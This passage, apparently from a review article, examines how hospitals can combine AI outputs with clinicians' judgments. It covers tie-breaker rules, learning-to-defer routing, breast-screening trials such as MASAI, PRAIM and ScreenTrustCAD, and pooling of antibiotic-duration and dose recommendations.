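Suppose each clinician finds 80% of melanomas and flags 20% of harmless moles, with unrelated errors:

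| AI's setting | Melanomas the procedure finds | Harmless moles it flags |
|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 64% | 4% |
| Finds 85% of melanomas and flags 8% of harmless moles | 91% | 7% |
| Finds 95% of melanomas and flags 20% of harmless moles | 94% | 10% |
| Flags everything | 96% | 36% |

A hospital can choose any point along this range without retraining its clinicians, but at every setting the procedure misses a melanoma that both clinicians call harmless. A majority vote of three clinicians gives only one combination of missed disease and false alarms. In each of Berger's six datasets, not just the two of moles, the procedure missed less disease and raised fewer false alarms than the majority vote at at least one threshold.

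Baek and colleagues saw this trade-off with retinal photographs. When they raised the AI's target sensitivity for macular degeneration from 95% to 99.5%, one pair of specialists and the AI found 94.0% of diseased eyes, up from 85.4%. They cleared 96.7% of healthy eyes, down from 99.2%, and the specialists had slightly more disagreements to settle.

Clinicians correct false alarms more reliably than misses, so a hospital that mainly fears missed disease should set the AI to flag too much rather than too little. It also has to check that setting on its own patients, because a threshold may not perform as well on new images. Baek's main analysis used a threshold that the developers had chosen on other images to find 99% of disease, but on these photographs the AI alone found only about 93% of the macular degeneration and diabetic retinopathy.

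### Who should settle the disagreement?

Replacing the single tie-breaker with a more experienced one or a panel cannot correct the errors that the first clinician shares with the AI. In the worked example, the check can therefore catch at most 75% of the AI's errors, however good the later decision is.

| Who decides after a disagreement | Accuracy | Error-catching rate | Clinicians per case |
|---|---|---|---|
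| One colleague | 88.1% | 56% | 1.33 |
| A senior clinician who is right 90% of the time | 93.0% | 68% | 1.33 |
| A majority of three new clinicians | 91.2% | 63% | 1.77 |
| A majority of the first clinician and two colleagues | 86.3% | 70% | 1.51 |

Three new clinicians act as a single, more accurate tie-breaker, so they improve both accuracy and error-catching. If the first clinician's vote counts, their objection needs the support of only one of two colleagues. This catches more of the AI's errors but lowers accuracy, because mistaken objections also need only one supporter. A panel that includes the first clinician suits a hospital that cares more about stopping the AI's errors than about overall accuracy.

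A large majority against the AI is usually right. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* counted 86 instances in which five or more radiologists disagreed with an AI's reading of X-rays from children with brittle bones. The radiologists were right in 76 of them, mostly because the AI had missed a fracture. These figures don't show how often most radiologists made the same mistake as the AI.

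#### Using senior clinicians

The final answer does not depend on which clinician goes first, since the procedure amounts to a majority vote among the AI and the two clinicians. But a senior clinician who goes first has to review every case, while one who breaks ties reviews only the disagreements, about a third of cases in the example.

*Beyond AI advice* compared tie-breakers of different skill by dividing people in five of its datasets into low, middle and high performers. With a high performer as tie-breaker, low performers did 17 points better than with AI advice, and middle performers did 9.7 points better. With a low performer as tie-breaker, all three groups did between one and about three points worse than with AI advice.

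These gains are probably overestimated. The researchers ranked people by the same answers they then used to break ties, so some high performers had just been lucky on those cases. In one skin cancer dataset, each dermatologist had judged only 15 images. A hospital that chose tie-breakers by past record would probably see a smaller improvement on new patients.

Seniority alone should not settle a disagreement. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a study from Singapore, junior residents were right in 33% of their disagreements with the AI and consultants in 45%, so even consultants were wrong more often than the AI when they disagreed with it. A senior clinician called in to break the tie should judge the case afresh and not treat the first clinician's objection as proof that the AI is wrong.

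The simulations also assume that the tie-breaker sees neither earlier answer. Seeing them might help to catch errors. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers saw the first reader's opinion. When that opinion was wrong, they had about twice the odds of reaching the right final decision if it came from an AI rather than a person. They also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly flagged. Final accuracy was lower with the AI as first reader (80.8%) than with a person (85.0%) because the AI's threshold produced more false alarms.

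### Calling a clinician when the AI is unsure

A hospital could also call a second clinician when the AI's output shows low confidence. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) describes a method that lists the answers that are plausible given the AI's output and calls an expert if the list has more than one. It chooses the expert with the best record at telling those answers apart.

For example, an AI might be unable to tell melanoma from a harmless mole. The method then compares dermatologists on past cases in which the true diagnosis and the dermatologist's answer were each one of those two. It selects the dermatologist who was right most often on those cases, even if another is more accurate overall.

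Calling a second clinician when the AI's confidence is low can provide a second opinion on cases where the first clinician has made the same mistake as the AI. But under majority voting, the AI and the first clinician would outvote the second, so the hospital would need a further rule, such as asking a third clinician and ignoring the AI's vote. If the AI is confident and wrong, only the first clinician's disagreement can trigger a review. Using both triggers should catch more errors than using either alone, but it would require more readings.

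Agreement among several AI agents can serve as a measure of confidence, but only if they have not consulted each other. *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (2026) tested groups of three agents on medical questions. Their agreement before consulting was a useful sign of whether to trust the answer, but their agreement afterwards was nearly useless. When agents who had first split two to one all agreed after consulting, they were right at most 63% of the time. A hospital should therefore use the agents' first answers to decide whether to call a clinician.

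### Learning which clinician to ask

Some algorithms learn from past cases when to rely on the AI and when to ask a clinician, an approach called learning to defer. When several clinicians are available, the algorithm also has to choose among them. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025), in *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing*, describe the task as assigning each case to an expert while balancing accuracy against cost.

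In *MPD²-Router*, Zhan (2026) built such a system to detect glaucoma, an eye disease that damages the optic nerve. The system uses the AI's uncertainty, the quality of the photograph, the shape of the optic nerve and how unusual the image is to decide whether to keep the AI's answer or send the case to one of up to 12 graders. Its training penalises missed disease more than false alarms, and also penalises sending too many cases to graders or relying too heavily on a few of them.

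On 899 test photographs, the AI alone was right 75.5% of the time. The system sent 43.7% of the photographs to a grader and was right 96.0% of the time. The gain came from removing false alarms, since the share of glaucoma cases found fell from 93.2% to 88.7%. A screening programme that mainly aims to avoid missing glaucoma could therefore be worse off with the system, despite the large rise in accuracy. One of the three image collections had no expert decisions, so Zhan had to use artificial ones.

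The workload can become very uneven. One rival method that Zhan tested sent 88% of its deferred cases to a single grader. Another sent 75% of all cases to a grader and was still less accurate than Zhan's system.

Having more experts to choose from can even make such a system worse, as Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When More Experts Hurt*, show. Standard training treats each expert as another possible output alongside the diagnoses. Suppose an image has a 90% chance of showing melanoma and each of n experts is right 80% of the time. The target for "melanoma" during training shrinks from 0.9 to

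0.9/(1 + 0.8n),

which is 0.5 with one expert and 0.12 with eight. The targets for the wrong diagnoses shrink in proportion, so the gap between right and wrong narrows and the AI learns less from each example.

On MiceBone, a set of images labelled by people, the error rate of a standard method rose from 15.2% with two experts to 16.7% with eight. The method also left fewer cases to the AI, so it used more of the experts' time. Liu and colleagues instead count only one expert per training case, the one the system rates most highly among those who were right. With this change, the error rate with eight experts was 13.4%.

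Learning to defer suits a hospital that wants accuracy from limited staff time and has a long record of its clinicians' answers. It is less suitable for catching unexpected errors, because the same algorithm that relies on the AI also determines which cases a person sees. In Zhan's test, the system left 56% of photographs to the AI alone. The tie-breaker procedure can miss errors too, but one clinician judges every case and can disagree even when the AI is confident.

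## What has breast screening shown about combining two readers with AI?

Most of the evidence on calling a second clinician comes from answers that researchers combined on a computer afterwards. Breast screening is the largest test on real patients, because many countries already have two people read every mammogram and a procedure for settling disagreements. Replacing one of the two readers with AI comes close to the tie-breaker procedure. Researchers have tried this and several other arrangements on hundreds of thousands of women. One study used more than three years of follow-up, which helps to show whether clinicians were right to overrule the AI.

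### Two readers and a meeting

Each reader, usually a radiologist, decides whether a mammogram looks normal or the woman should be recalled for more tests. If both readers clear her, nobody looks at the images again. In Germany, if either reader is suspicious, both meet with a head radiologist and decide together. British centres use arbitration, in which further readers may make the decision. Some arbitrate only disagreements, while others also arbitrate cases that both readers wanted to recall.

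The two readings are not always independent. German readers judge separately, but in the Swedish region of Skåne the second reader can see the first reader's decision. At the meeting that follows, readers discuss the case rather than pool their judgments.

In double reading, a case stays open if either reader finds it suspicious, and a meeting then removes false alarms. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* reports that double reading with arbitration finds 6% to 15% more cancers while keeping recalls low. In a Danish study of 257,671 mammograms, *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, sensitivity was 63.7% for the first reader and 73.9% for two readers with arbitration, while specificity stayed at about 98%.

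Arbitration can also miss cancers. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026), new pairs of readers arbitrated old cases from two London centres. When the original readers were both human, arbitration cut the share of healthy women recalled from 8.7% to 3.5%. But the new arbitrators also cleared 26 of the 352 women whose cancers the original screening had found.

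The main drawback of double reading is the labour it requires. Britain has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs, according to Warren and colleagues, and most of its double-read mammograms are normal.

### Where the AI goes

The DREAM challenge, an international contest to build programs that read mammograms, gave an early sign that AI could help. In the results, published in 2020, no program did better than the radiologists, but the best programs combined with one radiologist's assessment were more accurate than the radiologist alone. Since then, researchers have put AI into screening in four main ways.

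| Arrangement | What radiologists know about the AI's answer before judging | Who checks whom |
|---|---|---|
| AI replaces one of two readers | Nothing | The radiologist and the AI check each other, and people settle disagreements |
| AI sorts mammograms into single or double reading | Its risk score | One radiologist checks the AI on most mammograms, and two do so on the riskiest |
| AI alerts a radiologist who has called a suspicious image normal | Whether it tagged the image as normal | The AI checks the radiologist, who can reject the alert |
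| AI reads in addition to two radiologists | Nothing | The AI checks both radiologists, and people review what only the AI flagged |

The first and last arrangements keep the initial human readings independent of the AI. The people who settle disagreements usually do see its answer.

### Replacing a reader

In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial with about 55,000 women, two radiologists and an AI read every mammogram. If at least one of the three flagged a mammogram, it went to a consensus meeting. The researchers could therefore compare different pairs of readers on the same mammograms. One radiologist and the AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with a 95% interval from no gain to 9% more, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. The radiologist and AI also recalled 4% fewer women.

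The AI alone found about as many cancers as the two radiologists. However, no woman in the trial had her images read by only one radiologist and the AI, so the comparison can't show whether radiologists would read differently if they knew no colleague was reading the same images.

Warren and colleagues used records of 45,602 women to test replacing the second reader with a Google AI, and had 22 readers arbitrate in pairs. Sensitivity was 49.2% with the AI and 48.0% with two human readers, and specificity was 96.8% with the AI and 96.5% with two human readers. Both sensitivities look low because the researchers also counted cancers diagnosed up to 39 months after the mammogram, many of which no reader would have seen at the time.

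The AI halved the number of initial human readings but created more disagreements. At the centre that arbitrated only disagreements, arbitrations rose from 891 to 2,158. Assuming an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading, the AI still saved 36% of reading time there. That figure accounts for the 8.7% of women whose mammograms the AI could not process, such as those with implants.

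### Letting the AI decide how many people read

The MASAI trial in southern Sweden used AI to decide whether one or two radiologists would read a mammogram. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports on 105,915 women randomly assigned to this arrangement or to ordinary double reading. The AI, Transpara, gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, about 7% of the total.

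Radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 or more, they first read the images without the AI's marks on suspicious areas, then turned the marks on. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues wanted the score to influence the radiologists, as they explain in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. They expected a low score to reduce false alarms and a high one to reduce missed cancers.

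Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Interval cancers are those that screening did not find but doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years.

| | With AI | Ordinary double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
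| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Healthy women recalled | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44% less reading, the same reduction as in an interim analysis of the first 80,000 women, and found 29% more cancers. Interval cancers were 12% less common, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial does not establish a reduction. An increase of 20% or more, the limit the researchers set in advance, is unlikely.

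The rise in sensitivity should be interpreted with caution because doctors diagnosed more cancers in the AI group, about 420 compared with 355. These totals include about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, based on the rates in the table. Two large random groups should have started with similar numbers of cancers. Chance may explain part of the difference, but many of the extra cancers were probably ones that would have been found later, or never, in the other group. If the AI group had also had 355 cancers in total, its 82 interval cancers would give a sensitivity of about 77%.

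Finding a cancer earlier can still be valuable, and 53 of the 76 extra cancers were invasive. The other 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue and might never do so. None of the extra in situ cancers in the milk ducts was of the lowest grade, the kind most likely to be harmless.

MASAI therefore gives good evidence that radiologists using this AI can replace double reading without finding fewer cancers. It gives much weaker evidence that radiologists catch the AI's errors, because the trial changed the number of readers at the same time as it gave them the AI's scores and marks.

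### Tagging the normal and alerting on the suspicious

In the German PRAIM study, two radiologists still read each mammogram, using software that tagged images the AI classified as clearly normal. The software also had a "safety net" for images the AI classified as highly suspicious. If a radiologist called one of these normal, the software showed an alert, marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. The first reading was therefore only partly independent of the AI, since the radiologist could already see from a missing tag that the AI had not classified the image as clearly normal.

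In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) analysed data from 461,818 women screened at 12 sites. At least one radiologist used AI software for 260,739 of them. After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the other group, making the detection rate 17.6% higher with AI. Recall rates were similar in the two groups. More than half of the extra cancers were in situ.

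PRAIM was not randomised, and its radiologists chose whether to use the software for each mammogram. Some used it to read the mammograms tagged normal, then switched to their old program for the rest, which put more of the women with cancer into the comparison group. Before adjustment, the cancer detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 with the software and 6.0 without it. Several alternative methods of adjustment gave similar results, but the size of the gain depends on the adjustment in a way that MASAI's does not. The research team included staff of Vara, which makes the software.

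The alerts worked better than the average AI suggestion. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and changed their assessment after 1,077 of them. These changes led to 541 recalls and the detection of 204 cancers, about one for every 11 alerts. The researchers say screening would otherwise have missed these cancers, although a second radiologist reading separately might have flagged some of them.

Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were right. Eisemann and colleagues plan to find out from two to three years of follow-up.

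### What did people do when only the AI was suspicious?

A mammogram that the AI flags and both radiologists clear directly tests human checking, because the AI may have raised a false alarm, which people should dismiss, or found a cancer that both radiologists missed. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, counted the consensus meeting's decisions for each combination of flags.

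| Who flagged the mammogram | Mammograms | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 |
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 |
| Both radiologists, but not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 |

The radiologists at the meeting dismissed more than 95% of the flags that came only from the AI. They were three times as likely to recall a woman when only a radiologist had flagged her, yet those recalls found about half as many cancers. They seem to have given too much weight to their colleagues' flags, or too little to the AI's.

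Recalls were much less likely to find cancer when the AI had not flagged the mammogram. In those cases, the meeting recalled 623 women and found 18 cancers, or one for every 35 recalls, compared with one for every 3.4 recalls when the AI had flagged the mammogram. Ignoring every flag the AI didn't share would have spared 605 women a needless recall, but it would also have missed those 18 cancers, which human readers had caught.

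These figures don't prove that the meeting should have recalled more of the women whom only the AI flagged. The meeting presumably recalled the most suspicious cases, so the other 1,800 women probably had cancer less often than the 86 it recalled. The table also includes only cancers found after a recall, so it omits any that the meeting wrongly dismissed.

In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026), readers in Aberdeen saw the AI's opinion only after routine double reading had ended without a recall. The AI flagged 1,345 of these mammograms. The readers recalled 55 of the women and found 11 cancers, in addition to the 106 found by routine screening. Four of the 11 had already been through arbitration, so in those cases the AI's flag led people to reverse a decision they had made together.

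Most of the reviews in Aberdeen took less than 30 seconds. The usual reason for dismissing a flag was that the suspicious area had not changed since an earlier mammogram.

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) reports that 861 extra mammograms in Germany went to the consensus meeting because only the AI had flagged them. Clinicians at the meeting recalled 149 of the women, about 17%, and found ten cancers.

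#### Were the dismissals right?

Warren and colleagues can answer this better than the others because they knew which women developed cancer in the following years. The AI recommended recalling 3,124 women who turned out to be healthy, and the arbitrators overruled it on 2,307 of them (74%). But they also overruled it on 93 women who had cancer or later developed it. Original screening had found 13 of these cancers, 28 were interval cancers, and 52 were found at the next screening round.

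The arbitrators were therefore right about 25 times for each time they were wrong. Someone who thinks that missing a chance to find a cancer is more than 25 times as bad as a needless recall would want them to defer to the AI more often. The true ratio may be higher, because recalling a woman does not guarantee finding her cancer. The researchers could compare locations for 84 of the 93 women, and for 36 of them the AI had marked the wrong place.

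Arbitration removed almost all the benefit of the AI's early warnings. Before arbitration, the first reader and the AI had flagged 32% of the interval cancers and 34% of those found at the next round. After arbitration, only about 8% to 9% of each group were still flagged, compared with 6% for two human readers. Most of the arbitrators had said they only "somewhat trusted" the AI. Earlier mammograms may also have misled them. These were available for 75% of the women whose cancers they wrongly dismissed, but for only about half of all the cases they arbitrated with the AI as second reader. Access to earlier images usually gives people an advantage over the AI, which did not use them, but a slow-growing cancer can look much the same on images taken three years apart.

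Simulations can miss this human effect. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested the same version of Google's AI on mammograms from five British screening services. Detection rose by 17.7% when the researchers simulated replacing the second reader with the AI. With real arbitrators, Warren and colleagues found 7.8 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 7.6, a difference that could be due to chance. The samples differed, so arbitration may not explain the whole gap, but a simulation that assumes arbitrators will recognise the cancers the AI finds early probably overestimates detection.

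So people who settle disagreements in screening are good at removing the AI's false alarms but poor at recognising cancers that only the AI has found. A programme could raise the AI's threshold so that its flags are rarer and more often right. PRAIM's alerts suggest that this can work. They were limited to the 1.5% of mammograms that the AI rated most suspicious, and about a quarter of the alerts shown led to a recall. In Aberdeen, by contrast, the AI flagged 12% of mammograms that routine reading had not recalled, so readers had good reason to expect any given flag to be false.

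### The mammograms that one person reads

Only mammograms that somebody has flagged reach the consensus meeting. The AI's most dangerous error is giving a cancer a low score, and under MASAI's rules the only check on that error is one radiologist, who knows the score is low.

In the interim analysis, 92% of the mammograms in the AI group were each read by only one radiologist. Among the 30,464 with scores of 1 to 7, radiologists found six cancers, or one in about 5,000. They found another 30 among the 6,351 with scores of 8 or 9. These cancers show that radiologists sometimes catch the AI's errors, but not how often. A radiologist who reads about 5,000 normal mammograms for each cancer may well stop looking closely.

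The trial's overall rate of interval cancers is reassuring about the arrangement as a whole, but it can't show how single reading performed on low-risk mammograms, because extra cancers found among high-risk mammograms could offset extra misses among low-risk ones. Splitting the interval cancers by risk score would not be enough either, because the researchers did not run the AI on the control group's mammograms. They therefore can't compare low-risk women whose mammograms had one reader with similar women whose mammograms had two. They planned to store the trial's images for later analysis, and running the AI on the control group's images would allow that comparison.

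Norwegian data give a rough idea of what a second reader adds. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* examined 949 cancers found at screening by two radiologists, 69 of which had an AI score below 10. In 21 of those 69 cases, only one of the two radiologists had spotted the cancer. A single reader chosen at random would have missed about half of the 21, or roughly 1% of the 949 cancers. MASAI's radiologists also had the AI's marks for scores of 8 and 9, which might have helped them find some of these cancers.

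Interval cancers are a larger unknown. In the same data, 60% of them scored below 10, and 36% scored 7 or less. Many were probably invisible at screening, so a second reader would not have found them all. A better AI may not solve this problem soon. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a newer version of the program gave the top score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but did not give it to more of the interval cancers.

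The types of cancer found matter as well as the number. In Lehnen's study, Transpara gave 13 of 115 cancers a score below 10, and human readers caught them. Four were triple-negative, an aggressive type, and three of these had scores of 7 or less. The invasive cancers that only the AI found all had features of a slower-growing type. With such small numbers this could be chance, but it is a reason not to assume that finding one extra cancer makes up for missing another.

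PRAIM offers weak evidence that a "normal" tag makes radiologists less watchful. They spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms with the tag and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert. In the AI group, they found 20 cancers among 154,891 mammograms that the AI classified as normal, or 1.3 per 10,000. In the comparison group, they found 25 among 107,164 such mammograms, or 2.3 per 10,000. This difference may have arisen because radiologists could switch to the ordinary software for an image that worried them, but the tag's possible effect still deserves a randomised test.

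There is also a case for letting the AI clear these mammograms alone. In PRAIM's AI group, this would have missed the 20 cancers, but it would have spared 1,885 healthy women a recall and cut the human reading by more than half. No one would check for cancers the AI had missed until a woman noticed symptoms or came back for her next screening.

### Trials under way

The largest trial so far is EDITH, in Britain, planned to include 660,000 women at 30 screening centres. The University of Warwick's *EDITH* describes three groups. The first has standard double reading. In the second, the AI looks for missed cancers after a human reader has judged the mammogram. In the third, the AI first classifies each mammogram as high or low risk. A person will read every image, and human arbitrators will make the final decisions. The BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* reports that EDITH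 will test five AI systems, so its results should depend less on a single product than MASAI's do.

The trial's main outcomes are cancer detection and recalls, and ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025) lists it as recruiting. The researchers will follow women for four years after their screening episode ends, which is long enough to include the next routine mammogram, three years later, and to count the cancers among women the AI classified as low risk. If they also run the AI on the standard group's mammograms, they could compare low-risk women under AI-assisted screening with similar women who had ordinary double reading.

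## Does pooling work for prescribing, where the right answer is often disputed?

Most prescriptions can't be checked against a later result the way many diagnoses can. In breast screening, follow-up eventually shows which women had cancer after readers cleared them, and a biopsy can show which dermatologists were right about a mole. But a patient receives only one of the doses that doctors might recommend, so nobody learns what the others would have done. The effect of that dose may take weeks to appear. By then, doctors may have changed the treatment many times, and they can't tell which decision made the difference.

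Researchers usually compare prescriptions with a guideline or an expert panel's opinion. Both can be wrong, and both involve choices about whose interests matter most. A longer course of antibiotics may feel safer for one patient, while shorter courses for everyone slow the spread of drug-resistant bacteria, so two doctors who agree on the medical facts can still choose different lengths. In *Individualized Therapy Optimization for Type 2 Diabetes*, general practitioners doubted an AI's suggestion to replace one type of diabetes drug with another because of cost and side effects, although some thought the advice medically sound. Pooling judgments can't settle a disagreement about priorities, though it can cancel out unrelated mistakes.

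In prescribing, the answer may also be a dose, and pooling the doses clinicians propose can produce one that none of them chose.

### How long should antibiotics last?

Krockow and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on pooled prescribing. They reused a 2016 survey in which 787 infection specialists from 57 countries recommended how long to treat 15 invented patients. These specialists advised other departments on antibiotics at least once a week, so they probably followed guidelines more closely than most prescribers do.

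The researchers took the right answer from American and French guidelines, accepting anything between the shortest and longest course that either recommended. In five cases only one length was acceptable, so an answer one day off counted as wrong. The researchers then used a computer to draw random groups of 3 to 19 specialists and combine their answers using the mean, the median or the lower quartile, which is the value a quarter of the way through the answers when sorted from shortest to longest. They repeated this 10,000 times for each group size and method.

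Almost two-thirds of the individual recommendations followed the guidelines. Taking the median improved compliance in 12 of the 15 cases. Groups of three did better than individuals, and groups of 19 did best. Taking the mean reduced the typical size of errors but didn't bring many more answers within the guidelines. Taking the lower quartile helped overall but did badly in some cases.

Four of the cases show why the median usually did better than the mean:

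| Patient's condition | Guideline (days) | Mean of all answers | Median of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meningococcal meningitis in a child or teenager | 5–7 | 8.2 | 7 |
| *Staphylococcus aureus* in the blood, from a catheter | 14 | 11.9 | 14 |
| *E. coli* infection of the spine | 42 | 43.6 | 42 |
| Acute cholangitis, after successful drainage | 3 | 6.8 | 7 |

As a group grows, its mean approaches the value in the third column and its median approaches the value in the fourth. In the first three cases, a large group's mean falls just outside the guideline, while its median falls within it. Extreme answers are part of the reason. At least one specialist recommended 180 days for meningitis, an answer that would by itself add about nine days to the mean of a group of 19.

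### When a larger group is more reliably wrong

Neither rule works for the patient with acute cholangitis, an infection of the bile ducts, who had recovered quickly after doctors drained the ducts. The guideline recommended three days of antibiotics, but 82% of the specialists recommended more, usually five or seven days.

At most 18% of answers were therefore three days or less. With an odd number of members, a group's median can be that low only if more than half of them give such an answer. If members are drawn at random, the chances are:

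| Specialists in the group | Chance that the median is three days or less |
|---|---|
| 1 | 18% at most |
| 3 | 9% at most |
| 5 | 4% at most |
| 19 | less than 0.1% |

A small group occasionally gets the right answer because it happens to include several people who prefer short courses, but a large group almost never gets it right. In the simulations, pooling by the median did not improve compliance or reduce the size of the errors in this case.

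Krockow and colleagues suggest that the specialists were drawn to five and seven because those numbers are easy to remember, as a hand has five fingers and a week has seven days. Whatever the cause, the specialists share this bias, so pooling their judgments cannot cancel it.

The same bias would make these specialists a poor check on an AI. If the AI recommended three days, a group of five would almost always object, and by the guideline's standard the group would be wrong. Pooling would be least useful if the AI had learned the prescribers' own habit of recommending seven days from past prescriptions, because the group would probably confirm the mistake.

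The guideline may also be wrong. The researchers note that experts dispute these guidelines, and that trials had suggested some courses could safely be shorter than the guidelines then recommended. For an adult with uncomplicated pneumonia, the specialists' median was seven days, the longest course allowed. If a new guideline allowed only five, the same median would count as wrong.

### Mean, median or something lower?

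The best pooling rule depends partly on how much harm different errors do. The mean suits cases where harm grows with the square of the error, and the median suits cases where harm grows in proportion to the error. If too much of a drug is worse than too little, the pooled dose should be below the median.

Suppose each unit above the right dose does harm *a* and each unit below it does harm *b*. If every clinician's answer is equally likely to be the right dose, the least harmful choice on average is the one that has a share

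q = b/(a + b)

of the answers below it. When the two errors are equally harmful, q is one half, which gives the median. When an extra unit does three times as much harm as a missing one, q is one quarter, which gives the lower quartile.

For example, five doctors might propose 14, 16, 18, 20 and 30 units of insulin. The mean is 19.6, the median 18 and the lower quartile 16. If each unit too many counts as three points of harm and each unit too few as one, a dose of 16 units totals 26 points of harm across the five possible right answers, and a dose of 18 totals 32. The lower dose is better, provided the doctors' answers represent the range of doses that could be right.

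Krockow and colleagues tried the lower quartile for a different reason, to offset the tendency to prescribe for too long. It did better than the median in the three cases where the median did badly: cholangitis, a flare-up of chronic lung disease, and a skin infection. In a large group, the lower quartile would still be too high for cholangitis, because fewer than a quarter of the specialists recommended three days or less.

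A rule that corrects a bias in one case can make the pooled answer worse in another. For the *Staphylococcus* infection, the specialists' mean was already two days shorter than the guideline's duration, so using the lower quartile risks ending treatment too soon. A hospital would have to choose a rule for each kind of case, using past cases for which it trusts the right answer, and this is hardest to do where the right answer is disputed.

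Averages can also mislead when doctors disagree about the kind of treatment. Suppose half of a team wants to give a patient a litre of fluid to raise their blood pressure, and the other half wants to remove a litre to protect their heart. The average is to do nothing, which no one proposed. The team would do better to vote on whether to give or remove fluid, then average the amounts.

### Do doctors respond to what their colleagues prescribed?

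A hospital could show prescribers what their colleagues chose instead of calculating a pooled dose. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* tested something similar with its 86 intensive-care doctors. They prescribed fluids and a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The doctors saw only the medical data for some patients, and for others they also saw either an AI's doses, with or without an explanation, or a chart of the doses that other doctors had given to similar patients.

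| Extra information | Average difference in fluid dose (ml per hour) | Average difference in vasopressor dose (micrograms per kg per minute) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 | Neither |
| AI's doses | 90 | 0.05 | Both |
| AI's doses with an explanation | 85 | 0.05 | Both |

The AI's doses clearly influenced prescriptions, while the effect of other doctors' doses could have been due to chance. This doesn't prove that doctors trust an AI more than their peers, because the differences in dose were fairly similar and the researchers don't report a direct test of one against the other. They also didn't adjust for the number of comparisons, which increases the risk of a chance finding.

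The two kinds of information also looked different. The AI gave one number for each drug, while the chart showed a range, which may often have included the dose a doctor already had in mind. The "peers" were doctors in Boston who had never judged these patients. They had treated other patients between 2001 and 2012, who were matched by computer for similarity. Five current colleagues who had assessed the same patient might have more influence.

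The doctors were lukewarm about seeing AI and peer suggestions together. On a usefulness scale from 1 to 5, trainees rated the combination 2.98 and senior doctors rated it 2.39.

Peer information did change some doctors' minds in a later study, *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues, 2026). Twenty-five doctors training in intensive care thought aloud while planning treatment for four complex sepsis patients. Some displays showed them how often clinicians had chosen a given treatment for 100 similar patients.

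In four instances, doctors decided against their own plan after seeing that very few others had chosen it. One wanted to stop fluids and give a diuretic, a drug that removes fluid from the body, but looked for another way to deal with the excess fluid after learning that almost nobody had done this. Other doctors felt reassured when most of their peers had made the same choice. Some rejected the majority's choice, including one who thought that other clinicians had intervened when they should have waited.

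The display may have had more effect here because it could respond to the plan a doctor had just proposed. Doctors can ignore a chart of past doses more easily than being told that almost nobody chose their plan. But the study was too small to measure how often doctors reconsider, and the researchers didn't assess whether reconsidering led to better treatment. Learning that a plan is rare could also discourage a doctor from choosing a good one, such as a three-day course for cholangitis.

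A hospital that only displays colleagues' choices therefore can't assume that prescribers will act on them, and an accurate pooled judgment doesn't help the patient if the prescriber ignores it.

### Who notices an unsafe dose?

On the simulated ward described earlier, physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe doses. Festor and colleagues also found that the physicians asked for a second opinion in 40% of cases before seeing the AI's recommendation, 57% after an unsafe recommendation, and 36% after a safe one. Unsafe advice therefore led some physicians to involve a colleague without any rule requiring it. But junior physicians asked for help 70% of the time and senior physicians only 28%, so a hospital that lets prescribers decide when to ask will mostly check prescriptions by junior physicians.

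A member of the research team, playing the bedside nurse, tried to change each physician's mind about one of the unsafe doses. This persuaded two physicians, both junior, to accept the dose after they had decided to stop it.

If doctors with unusual habits were the ones who accepted unsafe advice, a hospital could compare each doctor's doses with the group's average and check the outliers. The physicians who missed the most unsafe doses started further from the average, but the relationship was not statistically significant. They missed only about 13 of the 76 unsafe doses, so a modest relationship could easily have gone undetected.

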